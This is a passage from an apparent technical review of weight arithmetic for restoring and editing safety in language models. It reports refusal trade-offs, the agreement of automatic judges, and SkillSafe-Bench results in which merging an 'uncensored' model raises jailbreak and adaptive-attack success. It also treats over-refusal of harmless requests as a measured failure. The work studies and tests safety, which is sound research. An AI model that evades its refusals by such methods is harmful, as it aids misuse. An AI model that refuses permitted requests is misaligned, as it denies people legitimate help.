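Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, build a limit on harmless refusals into the choice of coefficient. They train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply, and add the difference between the copies to the original. Their method changes only the weights that most affect refusal, under 5% of the total. For each model and type of harm, they try coefficients from 0.1 to 3 and look for the highest refusal rate that keeps harmless refusals below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. These are the results for crime-related requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

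| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Activation steering | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Weight edit, without selecting weights | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Weight edit, selected weights only | 83.6% | 2.6% |

The unselective weight edit refuses the largest share of harmful requests, 2.4 points more than the selective edit, but it also refuses six times as many harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both refusal rates together and comparing methods at settings where they refuse similar shares of harmful requests.

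After the edit for sexual content, Llama-3.2-3B refused a reported 12.8% of harmless requests, above the 10% cap. MMLU scores for general knowledge stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models checked, but IFEval scores for following exact instructions fell by as much as 8.5 points.

### Why a fixed value can fail on a new model

How far a coefficient moves the weights depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Multiplying a vector of length 4 by 0.5 moves the weights as far as multiplying one of length 2 by 1. The length depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Models also differ in how far their weights can move before other abilities degrade, and in how much damage needs repair, as the uneven results of RESTA's fixed coefficient of 0.5 suggest.

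Good coefficients vary a lot. Ilharco and colleagues found that 0.3 to 0.5 was often near the best when they added several image tasks, but the best value differed enough between experiments that they recommend tuning it each time. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did best near 1.0. Results changed smoothly with the coefficient, and scores on common-sense questions held up over a reasonable range, so a coarse sweep would have found a good value. The paper leaves automatic tuning to future work.

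Another reason to retest is that a good score before an edit doesn't show how well a model will tolerate it. Evidence comes from compression, which, like task arithmetic, changes a finished model's weights without further training. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, removed half the weights from several models with the same method. Before compression, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7 on financial calculation questions, close to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B's 77.3. Compression lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 21.5 points and Llama's by 5.3.

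### Measuring side effects

Llama Guard and similar classifiers label answers as safe or harmful, so they are unsuited to measuring excessive refusal. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a computer process, a correct classifier labels the refusal safe because it is harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore searches answers to harmless prompts for common refusal phrases. This works less well for base models, which often don't use those phrases when they refuse.

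The harmless prompts also need to be difficult enough. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current commercial models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. XSTest may still reveal excessive refusal in a small model after a crude edit, but a good score on it is weak evidence that the model doesn't refuse too much.

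A test of a weight edit should also run without any separate filter that blocks requests, because the edit can change only the model's own refusals. On the hard part of OR-Bench, such a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

Perplexity is a poor substitute for testing skills. It averages over ordinary text, where common words dominate, so it can hide the loss of a narrow ability. Ye and colleagues compared two ways of compressing Llama-3.1-8B. The version with the better perplexity (7.49 against 7.62) scored 57.2 on the financial calculation questions, compared with 61.0 for the other. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes two small compressed models with perplexities of 24.8 and 25.0, yet one could define 60.4% of a set of rare words and the other 29.1%.

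Perplexity does reveal severe damage, and in the same study it worsened roughly in line with the loss of definitions. But when researchers use perplexity to score a model's own writing, a low score can mislead. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a highly repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities because both were easy to predict.

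A repair test should therefore cover the specialist model's own task and some unrelated skills, and should include reading some of its answers. For the medical model in the invented table, the test could cover medical questions, arithmetic and following exact instructions, and include reading a few dozen ordinary consultations.

### How far to trust automatic judges

Most attack success rates depend on another model's verdicts, and the judges often disagree. Raw agreement can hide this when nearly all the answers get the same label. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

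κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call 95% of answers safe. If each picked those answers at random, they would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two widely used judges, Llama Guard and WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and other pairs scored 0.47 or 0.48. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares four classifiers and finds that most pairs score below 0.20. Some of these classifiers detect toxic language and others detect compliance with harmful requests, so they may disagree partly because they measure different things.

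A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of answers about overt harms, such as violence, and of answers that gave advice in regulated fields, such as finance. The judges were more reliable on overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, and the other judges mostly disagreed. A model specialized in medicine or finance could therefore be rated safe or unsafe depending on the judge.

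Changing the judge tends to affect comparisons between models less than it affects absolute rates. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that three additional judges agreed with the original one on 85% to 91% of answers to harmful requests. The defended model's compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever judge scored it. When Ye and colleagues changed the judge for their financial questions, scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the methods kept its direction.

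This supports a claim that one repair works better than another, but it is weaker support for a claim that attack success is below 5%. Even in a comparison, a judge could favour one model if an edit changes the style of its answers.

### SkillSafe-Bench

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built SkillSafe-Bench to check whether static tests give a fair picture of merged models. They made 120 merges, one for every combination of:

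- three aligned models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3
- two "skills": mathematics, and a public "uncensored" version of the same model with its refusals removed
- four methods: linear averaging, weighted addition, TIES and DARE-TIES
- five coefficients: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0

The static test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer harmful. Requiring both prevented some false alarms, but the HarmBench classifier alone agreed better with the researchers' hand labels. On the 100 answers they labelled, its kappa was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the combined rule and 0.42 for Llama Guard 3 alone.

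These are the static attack success rates for weighted addition:

| Model | Before merging | Added skill | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.5% | Mathematics | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | 19.5% | Uncensored | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama | 17.0% | Mathematics | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama | 17.0% | Uncensored | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral | 48.3% | Mathematics | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
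| Mistral | 48.3% | Uncensored | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

In Qwen, results differed by up to 50 points depending on the added skill. The starting model also mattered, since adding mathematics raised attack success only in Mistral. With all else equal, the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the merging algorithm.

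That conclusion is too broad, because each merge added only one vector. With one vector, linear averaging and weighted addition are the same formula, and TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve, so the methods were unlikely to give very different results. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists, TIES kept about twice as many refusals as plain averaging.

For the main adaptive test, an automated search adjusted each request to the model under test. This took about three and a half minutes per request, so the researchers used a random 50 of the 400 requests and only merges made by weighted addition. Both columns in this table cover the same 50 requests:

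| Model | Coefficient | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmerged | – | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen + mathematics | 0.2 | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen + mathematics | 0.6 | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen + mathematics | 1.0 | 12% | 36% |
| Llama, unmerged | – | 20% | 22% |
| Llama + mathematics | 0.2 | 8% | 6% |
| Llama + mathematics | 0.6 | 6% | 12% |
| Llama + mathematics | 1.0 | 4% | 10% |
| Mistral, unmerged | – | 50% | 50% |
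| Mistral + mathematics | 0.6 | 64% | 54% |

At a coefficient of 0.6, the Qwen and Llama merges are four points apart on the static test and 16 points apart on the adaptive one. Each figure is rough because the tests used so few requests. For example, the 95% interval for Qwen's 28% on the adaptive test runs from 17% to 42%. Further tests support the ranking, though. When the search ran five times as long, its success rate rose to 40% against Qwen's math merges and stayed at 12% against Llama's. Well-known jailbreak prompts succeeded against Qwen's math merges 66% to 76% of the time, and against Llama's 22% to 24%.

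Most of Qwen's weakness was present before merging. The unmerged Qwen model failed 48% of the adaptive tests, more than any of its math merges, and 76% of the tests with known jailbreak prompts. Ma and colleagues conclude that the merges often inherited their weakness from the starting model. A developer who tested only the merged model could easily mistake this inherited weakness for an effect of merging.

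The apparent safety benefit of adding mathematics came mostly from judging errors on requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The two judges often marked these as successful attacks, but HarmBench's official check, which looks for verbatim copying, found no successful copyright attacks on the unmerged or math-merged models. Excluding these requests widened the average gap between Qwen's static and adaptive results for the math merges from 17 points to 25, so the errors had hidden part of the gap.

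Ma and colleagues repeated the main comparison on three more models, each merged with mathematics at a coefficient of 0.6:

| Merged model | Static requests | Known jailbreak prompts | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% | 32% |

Gemma looks like the safest of the six models on plain requests, but known jailbreak prompts worked on it 60% of the time. Again, the weakness existed before the merge, when the rate was 64%. The paper calls Phi-4-mini robust, but this is true only for the known prompts, since the adaptive search succeeded against it more often than against the other two models.

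The results also weaken the paper's contrast between static and adaptive tests. The known jailbreak prompts are a fixed list, although the researchers kept the most compliant of six answers. On one Qwen merge, a single fixed prompt worked 74% of the time. A better static test would have exposed the weaknesses in Qwen and Gemma, while the adaptive search almost completely missed Gemma's. It is safer to conclude that passing a test with plain harmful requests shows little about resistance to attack, and that no single stronger test is enough either.

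The researchers had planned to headline a general gap between static and adaptive safety only if the average exceeded 15 points. The gap turned out to be large for some models and near zero for others, so they reported that static safety does not predict robustness and disclosed the change. They have tested no merge of a model larger than 14 billion weights. (They also look for a safety subspace in the weights, which is a separate question from these results.)

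### Which tests would show that safety was restored?

"Restored" means that the repaired model is as safe as the aligned model was before the damage. The evidence should therefore compare three models, the aligned original, the damaged fine-tune and the repaired version, with the same prompts, settings and judges. To justify the claim, a developer would need to show that:

- the repaired model's attack success rate is close to the original's on plain harmful requests that played no part in making the vector or choosing the coefficient
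- the same is true for known jailbreak prompts and for at least two different kinds of adaptive test
- the repaired model refuses about as few harmless requests as the original, including difficult ones and ordinary requests from its own field
- it keeps the specialist's skill and does about as well as the damaged model on unrelated tasks
- the result holds with a second judge and with people's labels for a sample of answers, including refusals and answers on which the judges disagree

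"Close" must be defined by a margin, which determines how many prompts the test needs. If both models have attack success rates near 10%, testing each on a separate set of 50 prompts leaves the difference uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 3 points takes about 770 prompts per model. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the number needed, but at three and a half minutes per request, an adaptive test with 770 prompts would take about 45 hours per model.

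The original tests of RESTA and EnchTable both fall short of this standard, since RESTA's included no adaptive attack and EnchTable's only one.

A model could pass all these tests and still be unsafe. If the original was as easy to jailbreak as Qwen, a perfect repair would restore that weakness along with the refusals. To call the model safe, and not just restored, a developer also has to set an absolute limit on attack success.

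## Why does weight arithmetic work in a nonlinear network?

Weight arithmetic seems to work for two reasons. First, fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the combined effect of several changes is close to the sum of their separate effects. Second, in a pre-trained network, each task vector mostly affects the output on inputs from its own task. The second reason has stronger support, but the evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, and the theory assumes that different tasks have different inputs.

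### A network with two weights

Take a tiny network whose output is the product of its two weights:

f = w₁ × w₂

At (1, 1) the output is 1. The table shows what happens when both weights move by the same step:

| Step in each weight | Change after adding the step | Change after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +8 | 0 |

With the small step, adding and subtracting have almost mirror-image effects. With the large ones they don't. If the first weight changes by a and the second by b, the output changes by

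(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

The a + b part is the first-order approximation, in which each weight contributes in proportion to its own change. The ab part is an interaction term, which depends on both changes. If the step is s for both weights, adding it changes the output by 2s + s² and subtracting it changes the output by −2s + s², because reversing the step reverses the sign of 2s but not of s². Negation can fail when the step is large, because the interaction term grows faster than the first-order part. At a step of 0.1, the interaction term is a twentieth of the first-order part. At a step of 2 the two are equal in size, so subtraction leaves the output unchanged, and at larger steps subtraction raises the output.

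Interaction terms also let two tasks interfere with each other. Suppose task A's vector is (1, 0) and task B's is (0, 1). Each vector alone raises the output by 1, but together they raise it by 3 rather than 2. A deep network multiplies weights from successive layers in much the same way, so its output contains a vast number of interaction terms.

### How close to linear is fine-tuning?

An early explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights too little for interaction terms to matter. This is the tangent-space hypothesis, named after the tangent line that touches a curve at one point and follows it closely nearby. It assumes that a first-order Taylor expansion describes the fine-tuned network well:

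f(x; w₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + τ · ∇f(x; w₀)

Here x is an input, w₀ the starting weights and τ the task vector. The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output on x changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so a step of (0.1, 0.1) gives a predicted change of 0.2. If the formula were exact, the effects of task vectors would add perfectly, and negating a task vector would always exactly reverse the change in output.

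Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether fine-tuning is nearly linear, using CLIP and the usual eight image tasks. They fine-tuned the models normally, then applied the task vectors to the linear formula instead of the real network. The formula scored well below the network on single tasks, but the two should have scored equally well if fine-tuning were nearly linear.

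It was still unclear whether arithmetic relies only on the linear part of what fine-tuning does, so they also added and subtracted the vectors in both versions, choosing the best coefficient for each. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks.

| Network and vectors | All eight added, ViT-B/32 | All eight added, ViT-L/14 | Target task subtracted, ViT-B/32 | Target task subtracted, ViT-L/14 |
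|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Real network, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Linear formula, same vectors | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Linear formula, vectors trained for it | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

The linear formula kept about 38% of the gain from adding the vectors on ViT-B/32 and about 52% on the larger ViT-L/14, so linearity alone doesn't explain the effect. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger models stay closer to the linear regime because each weight has to change less.

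The linear formula did better at subtraction, though, where lower accuracy is the aim. It also kept a larger share of its own single-task accuracy when all eight vectors were added (81.9% against 76.5% on ViT-B/32), so its tasks interfered less even though it was a worse classifier. The last row of the table shows the results of fine-tuning the linear version itself. These were the best of all, but such a model usually takes two to three times as long to run.

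Whether language models are closer to linear is unsettled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that their fine-tuning is nearly linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning isn't always nearly linear, and adds a penalty on distance from the starting weights to make it more linear.

Weight arithmetic may also work because of how training produces task vectors. According to *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), a single pass of plain gradient descent produces a task vector exactly equal to a constant times the negative gradient of the task's loss. Adding several such vectors is therefore the same as taking one training step on all the tasks together. Further passes introduce a second-order error, which the paper bounds for simple feed-forward networks. On image tasks, merging models after one pass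 worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

Ilharco and colleagues saw something similar in 2022. Their task vectors quickly settled into their final direction, and the accuracy of a merged model levelled off after a few hundred training steps. Higher learning rates hurt merged models more than individual ones, as we would expect if larger weight changes interact more.

The gradient account may also explain why subtraction left GPT-2 usable when gradient ascent did not. Subtracting a one-pass vector amounts to a single step of gradient ascent, using the gradient at the original weights. Ordinary gradient ascent recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the weights further as the error grows.

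Networks can also behave linearly between two fine-tuned models without following the tangent at the starting weights. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. At each layer, the averaged model's activations were often close to the average of the two models' activations. This helps explain why averaging works, but it is weaker evidence about subtraction, which is an extrapolation.

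### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Suppose each of n tasks has its own set of inputs and no input belongs to two tasks. The network is disentangled if, over some range of coefficients,

- f(x; w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; w₀ + λᵢτᵢ) for every input x of task i
- f(x; w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; w₀) for every input x that belongs to none of the tasks

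If the tasks are recognising cars and reading satellite photographs, the satellite vector must not change the output on any picture of a car. Neither vector may change the output on a picture of a dog.

The definition doesn't require linearity. Doubling the car vector's coefficient may change the output on cars in any way, as long as it doesn't change the output on anything else. The definition doesn't guarantee good performance either, because a vector can affect only its own task and still produce wrong answers there.

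Real networks meet the condition only roughly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks falls short. The disentanglement error ξ(λ₁, λ₂) is the sum of two shares:

- the share of task 1 predictions that differ between the model with only λ₁τ₁ and the model with both vectors
- the share of task 2 predictions that differ between the model with only λ₂τ₂ and the model with both vectors

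If adding the satellite vector changes 8 of 100 predictions on cars, and adding the car vector changes 5 of 100 predictions on satellite photographs, the error is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The measure covers only the first line of the definition and doesn't check inputs that belong to neither task, so it can't replace a control task.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed the error for coefficients from −3 to 3. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was low in a region around the original weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common finding that the best coefficient is below 1. The low-error region was wider in larger models. A T5 language model also had a low-error region for a single pair of tasks, judging film reviews and answering science questions.

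Low error close to the starting weights is weak evidence by itself, because the error is zero for any network when the coefficients are zero. The low-error region has to include coefficients at which the vectors are useful. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) compared image models with different kinds of pre-training and found disentanglement in all of them, strongest in CLIP and weaker in two self-supervised models, MAE and DINO. But the best coefficients were between 0 and 0.15, and for DINO the best was zero. Adding the vectors usually gained at most three or four points over training a new final layer for each task.

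Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on each task from random weights, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding their task vectors to those random weights gave an average accuracy of 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

This failure came from a lack of separation between tasks in the randomly initialised network. Training from scratch probably also moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, but distance can't explain why the linear formula failed in the same way, with specialists at 27.8% and the merged model at 3.8%. A linear model has no interaction terms at any distance, so each vector must have changed the outputs on the other tasks' inputs.

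The mathematics of linear models shows what that separation consists of. In a linearised network, a training step on one image changes the output on another in proportion to the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

If the kernel is near zero for every pair of a car image and a satellite photograph, training on one task has little effect on the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues split CLIP's kernel into its main components and found that those the model used for satellite photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on cars. This difference was considerably smaller in a randomly initialised CLIP.

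### Why right angles are not enough

Ilharco and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation, that task vectors don't interfere because they are nearly perpendicular. *DivMerge* (2025) also reports cosine similarities close to zero between task vectors for language tasks, and takes them as a sign that the tasks will merge well.

However, with so many weights, we should expect right angles by default. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003. A low similarity also doesn't mean that two tasks are unrelated. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) reports fairly low similarities between the vectors of models trained on the same task in different languages, even English and German, although the researchers had expected the vectors to be similar.

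Perpendicular vectors can still interfere. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-weight network are perpendicular, yet they interact. Interference can occur without any interaction terms too. Consider a linear model:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Whether two task vectors interfere depends on the inputs, not just on the angle between the vectors. Suppose task A's vector is (1, 0) and task B's is (0, 1). If A's inputs are all (1, 1), adding B's vector changes A's scores by 1, as much as adding A's own vector does. If A's inputs are all (1, 0), adding B's vector doesn't change A's scores.

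To first order, then, task B leaves task A alone if

τ_B · ∇f(x; w₀) = 0 for every input x of task A

*Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, 2024) uses this product as a penalty during fine-tuning, which greatly reduced interference and removed the need to tune the coefficient. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the useful definition of a right angle depends on the task's data. The ordinary angle between weight vectors is the correct measure only in a special case. In the linear example, this is when the input features are uncorrelated and equally strong.

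Tests of merged models also show that the ordinary angle is a poor predictor of merging success. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) found no correlation between a task vector's cosine similarity to the merged vector and how much the merge improved that task. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), angles and distances between task vectors added little to predictions of merging success that already used gradients and the directions each fine-tune changed.

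High similarity between task vectors may be harmful. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 experiment that made task vectors more similar without changing how well each specialist model performed. This caused the merged model to collapse. A low cosine similarity therefore removes one possible cause of failure, but others may remain.

### What a proof for transformers requires

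Most of this theory relies on the linear formula. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved results for a nonlinear transformer, a drastically simplified version of the networks behind current language models.

Each of their tasks is a yes-or-no question about a sequence of tokens. A task has one pattern, a direction in the space of tokens. The answer is "yes" if the pattern occurs more often in the sequence than its exact opposite, and other tokens don't affect the answer. Two tasks are aligned if the cosine r between their patterns is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

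The edited model is

edited weights = w₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

Li and colleagues proved which values of λ are enough for each goal:

| Relation | Good at both tasks | Good at task 1, bad at task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (r = 0) | λ of about 1 or more | λ of 0 or less |
| Aligned (r > 0) | λ of about 1 − r or more | only if r is not too close to 1, with λ between 0 and a small positive limit |
| Contradictory (r < 0) | no suitable λ | negative λ, down to a limit proportional to 1/r² |

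The bound on task 1's error includes a term that rises in proportion to the size of the coefficient λ, whether λ is positive or negative.

For aligned tasks, the guarantee in the last column covers only adding little or none of the second vector, not subtracting it. If shared skills make toxic and ordinary writing partly aligned, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the toxicity subtraction that worked on GPT-2.

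Li and colleagues checked the pattern with an image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and changing how colour went with parity made two tasks irrelevant, aligned or contradictory. These are the accuracies on tasks 1 and 2 at the best λ for each goal:

| Relation | Keep both tasks | Keep only task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% and 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0% and 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
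| Aligned | 95.6% and 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2% and 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5% and 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2% and 5.0% (λ = −1.0) |

The results match the theory. For aligned tasks, no amount of subtraction removed one task without damaging the other. But as with CLIP and handwritten digits, the 5.0% for contradictory tasks is too far below chance to be explained by forgetting. In the main version of this test, 95% of odd digits were red in task 1 and only 5% in task 2, so a model that applied task 1's colour rule would get about 5% on task 2.

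The proof also covers new tasks whose pattern is partly a mixture of known ones, as in the analogies with lions and sketches. In the digit test, adding 1.2 times one vector and subtracting 0.6 times another gave 91.7% on a third task, compared with 88.1% and 45.1% for the two specialists and 92.2% for direct training. A rank-one version of each task vector also works nearly as well, which gives some theoretical support to low-rank and trimmed vectors.

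The theorem relies on severe simplifications. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, the irrelevant tokens are all at right angles to the task's pattern, and the output weights stay fixed during training. The starting weights are random, so the model can't do task 2 to begin with, which is why λ = 0 counts as successful removal when the tasks are irrelevant to each other. The theorem shows when an edited model will be bad at task 2, but not that subtraction removes something a model learned in pre-training, which is what developers want to do with toxicity.

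### Building the separation into training

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proposes that weight disentanglement is caused by task-feature specialisation, meaning that different tasks rely on different internal features. Each column of a weight matrix corresponds to one feature. If recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits rely on different features, fine-tuning on digits changes columns that the output on cars doesn't depend on. The paper proves that complete specialisation leads to disentanglement, assuming the linear formula holds.

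Specialisation should also make the columns used by different tasks perpendicular, and in CLIP the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. But random columns would cluster there too, so this is weak evidence of specialisation. According to the paper, complete specialisation rarely occurs, because related tasks share features.

Its training method, OrthoReg, therefore tries to create the separation. For each layer's weight change ΔW, it adds a penalty to the training error:

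penalty = ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular and have length 1. According to the paper, the penalty limits the length of each task vector and pushes the vectors of different tasks towards right angles. If we also assume that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's own vector, this would reduce interference.

On ViT-L/14, OrthoReg raised the merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. Normalised accuracy, the share of the specialists' performance that the merged model keeps, rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, which the paper interprets as a near-total absence of interference. But dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the specialists' own accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%, so part of the rise in normalised accuracy came from weaker specialists.

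Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, tried to get the benefits of a linear model without its running cost. Their method, DELTA, trains two copies of the model at once:

1. The teacher is the linearised version. It learns the task under a penalty for changing its output on other inputs.
2. The student is an ordinary network. It learns the same task under the same penalty, and also learns to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer.
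3. At each step, the method multiplies both task vectors by the same random number between 0.5 and 1 before comparing activations. The student therefore has to match the teacher at many strengths.
4. Afterwards, only the student's task vector is kept for adding or subtracting.

The matching uses activations but produces a change in weights. The penalty in steps 1 and 2 is τᵀGτ, where the matrix G makes the penalty equal to the average squared first-order change in output over a set of reference inputs. The image inputs came from a broad collection of photographs, and the text inputs came from 100,000 web passages. Unlike Yoshida's penalty, this one needs no data from the tasks that will later be added to the merge.

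The T5 model in this table learned from six datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first four columns show average accuracy after adding all the vectors. The last column shows accuracy on the unwanted task after subtraction, where lower is better.

| Training method | ViT-B/32, coefficient 1 | ViT-B/32, best coefficient | T5, coefficient 1 | T5, best coefficient | ViT-B/32, subtraction |
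|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 78.2% | 20.4% |
| Linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| Linearised with Yoshida's penalty | 85.0% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 9.6% |

Adding ordinary vectors at full strength made both models worse than they were before any fine-tuning (48.4% for ViT-B/32 and 61.7% for T5). DELTA's vectors worked as well at full strength as at the best coefficient.

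The second and third rows give some of the clearest evidence that linearity isn't enough. Both models are linear, but the one that also limits effects on other tasks does better at addition and subtraction. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, also state that linearisation alone doesn't ensure disentanglement.

To find which part of DELTA mattered most, Sommariva and colleagues removed each part in turn. Matching the teacher did most to make the student behave linearly, and the penalty did most to confine each vector's effect to its own task. Either part alone improved merging, but the penalty alone came closer to the full method, so they conclude that localised effects matter more than linearity.

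That conclusion is based on adding task vectors. In subtraction, DELTA did no better than plain linearised training on ViT-B/32 and worse on ViT-L/14 (11.7% against 7.1%), although it did less damage to the control task. Linearity might matter more for subtraction because, as in the two-weight network, interaction terms can prevent subtracting a task vector from having the opposite effect of adding it, even with only one task. DELTA also takes three times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory.

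### When the inputs are not separate

The definition of disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, but honesty and politeness can both apply to the same prompt. If they both apply to every prompt, the definition requires the combined model to match both the honesty-only model and the politeness-only model, which is possible only if those two models behave identically.

A developer who combines two alignment traits wants both changes to appear in the same answer. Localisation can't achieve this, because it keeps each vector's effect on separate inputs. Linearity would help more, because it makes the effects add up. So the finding that localisation matters more than linearity may not hold for alignment traits.

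In one small experiment of this kind, Sommariva and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to be more helpful and another to change how long its answers were. They then added the helpfulness vector in full and varied the coefficient of the length vector. They matched the students to linearised teachers but left out the penalty for affecting other inputs. This gave nearly as good a trade-off between the two traits as fully linear training did, as scored by a reward model. The students also predicted people's preferences better than ordinary fine-tunes did, though slightly worse than the linear models.

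Refusal fits the definition better, because a good safety vector should change the answers to harmful requests and leave other answers unchanged. But a harmful medical question is an input for both a safety vector and a medical vector, and the image experiments don't test such overlaps.

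## Do safety and other broad traits have their own directions in the weights?

Safety and other broad traits probably don't have their own directions in the weights, at least in the strong sense. Removing a single direction from the weights of one Qwen model made it answer three times as many harmful requests and barely changed its maths and general knowledge. But training can remove refusals by changing quite different weights, and deleting the supposed safety directions from a fine-tune makes it less useful as well as less harmful. Similarly, a malice direction that matters a great deal in the activations can be almost absent from the weight changes.

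Broad traits don't fit the theory of weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. Recognising cars is a task with its own inputs, pictures of cars, but malice can show in an answer on any subject. If such traits can be edited separately, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because they use weight directions that other abilities don't. Some repair methods assume this. *LSSF*, for instance, treats safety as a small set of directions isolated from the model's general abilities.

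### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who writes that safety "has a direction" in the weights could mean any of these:

- **A vector changes the trait.** Adding or removing it makes the model refuse more or less often.
- **The vector changes only the trait.** The model's skills and its answers to harmless requests stay the same.
- **The trait is stored there.** Deleting those directions deletes the trait, and training can't change the trait without changing them.

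A toy network shows how the claims come apart. Weight a turns signs of harm in a request into an internal signal, weight b turns that signal into a refusal, and weight c handles medical questions:

refusal score = a × b × harm

medical score = c × medical content

All three weights start at 1. Setting b to 0 ends all refusals without changing the medical score, so b affects only refusal. But refusal isn't stored in b, because setting a to 0 would also end refusals, even with b still at 1. When b is 0, a still detects harm, so retraining b alone would restore the refusals.

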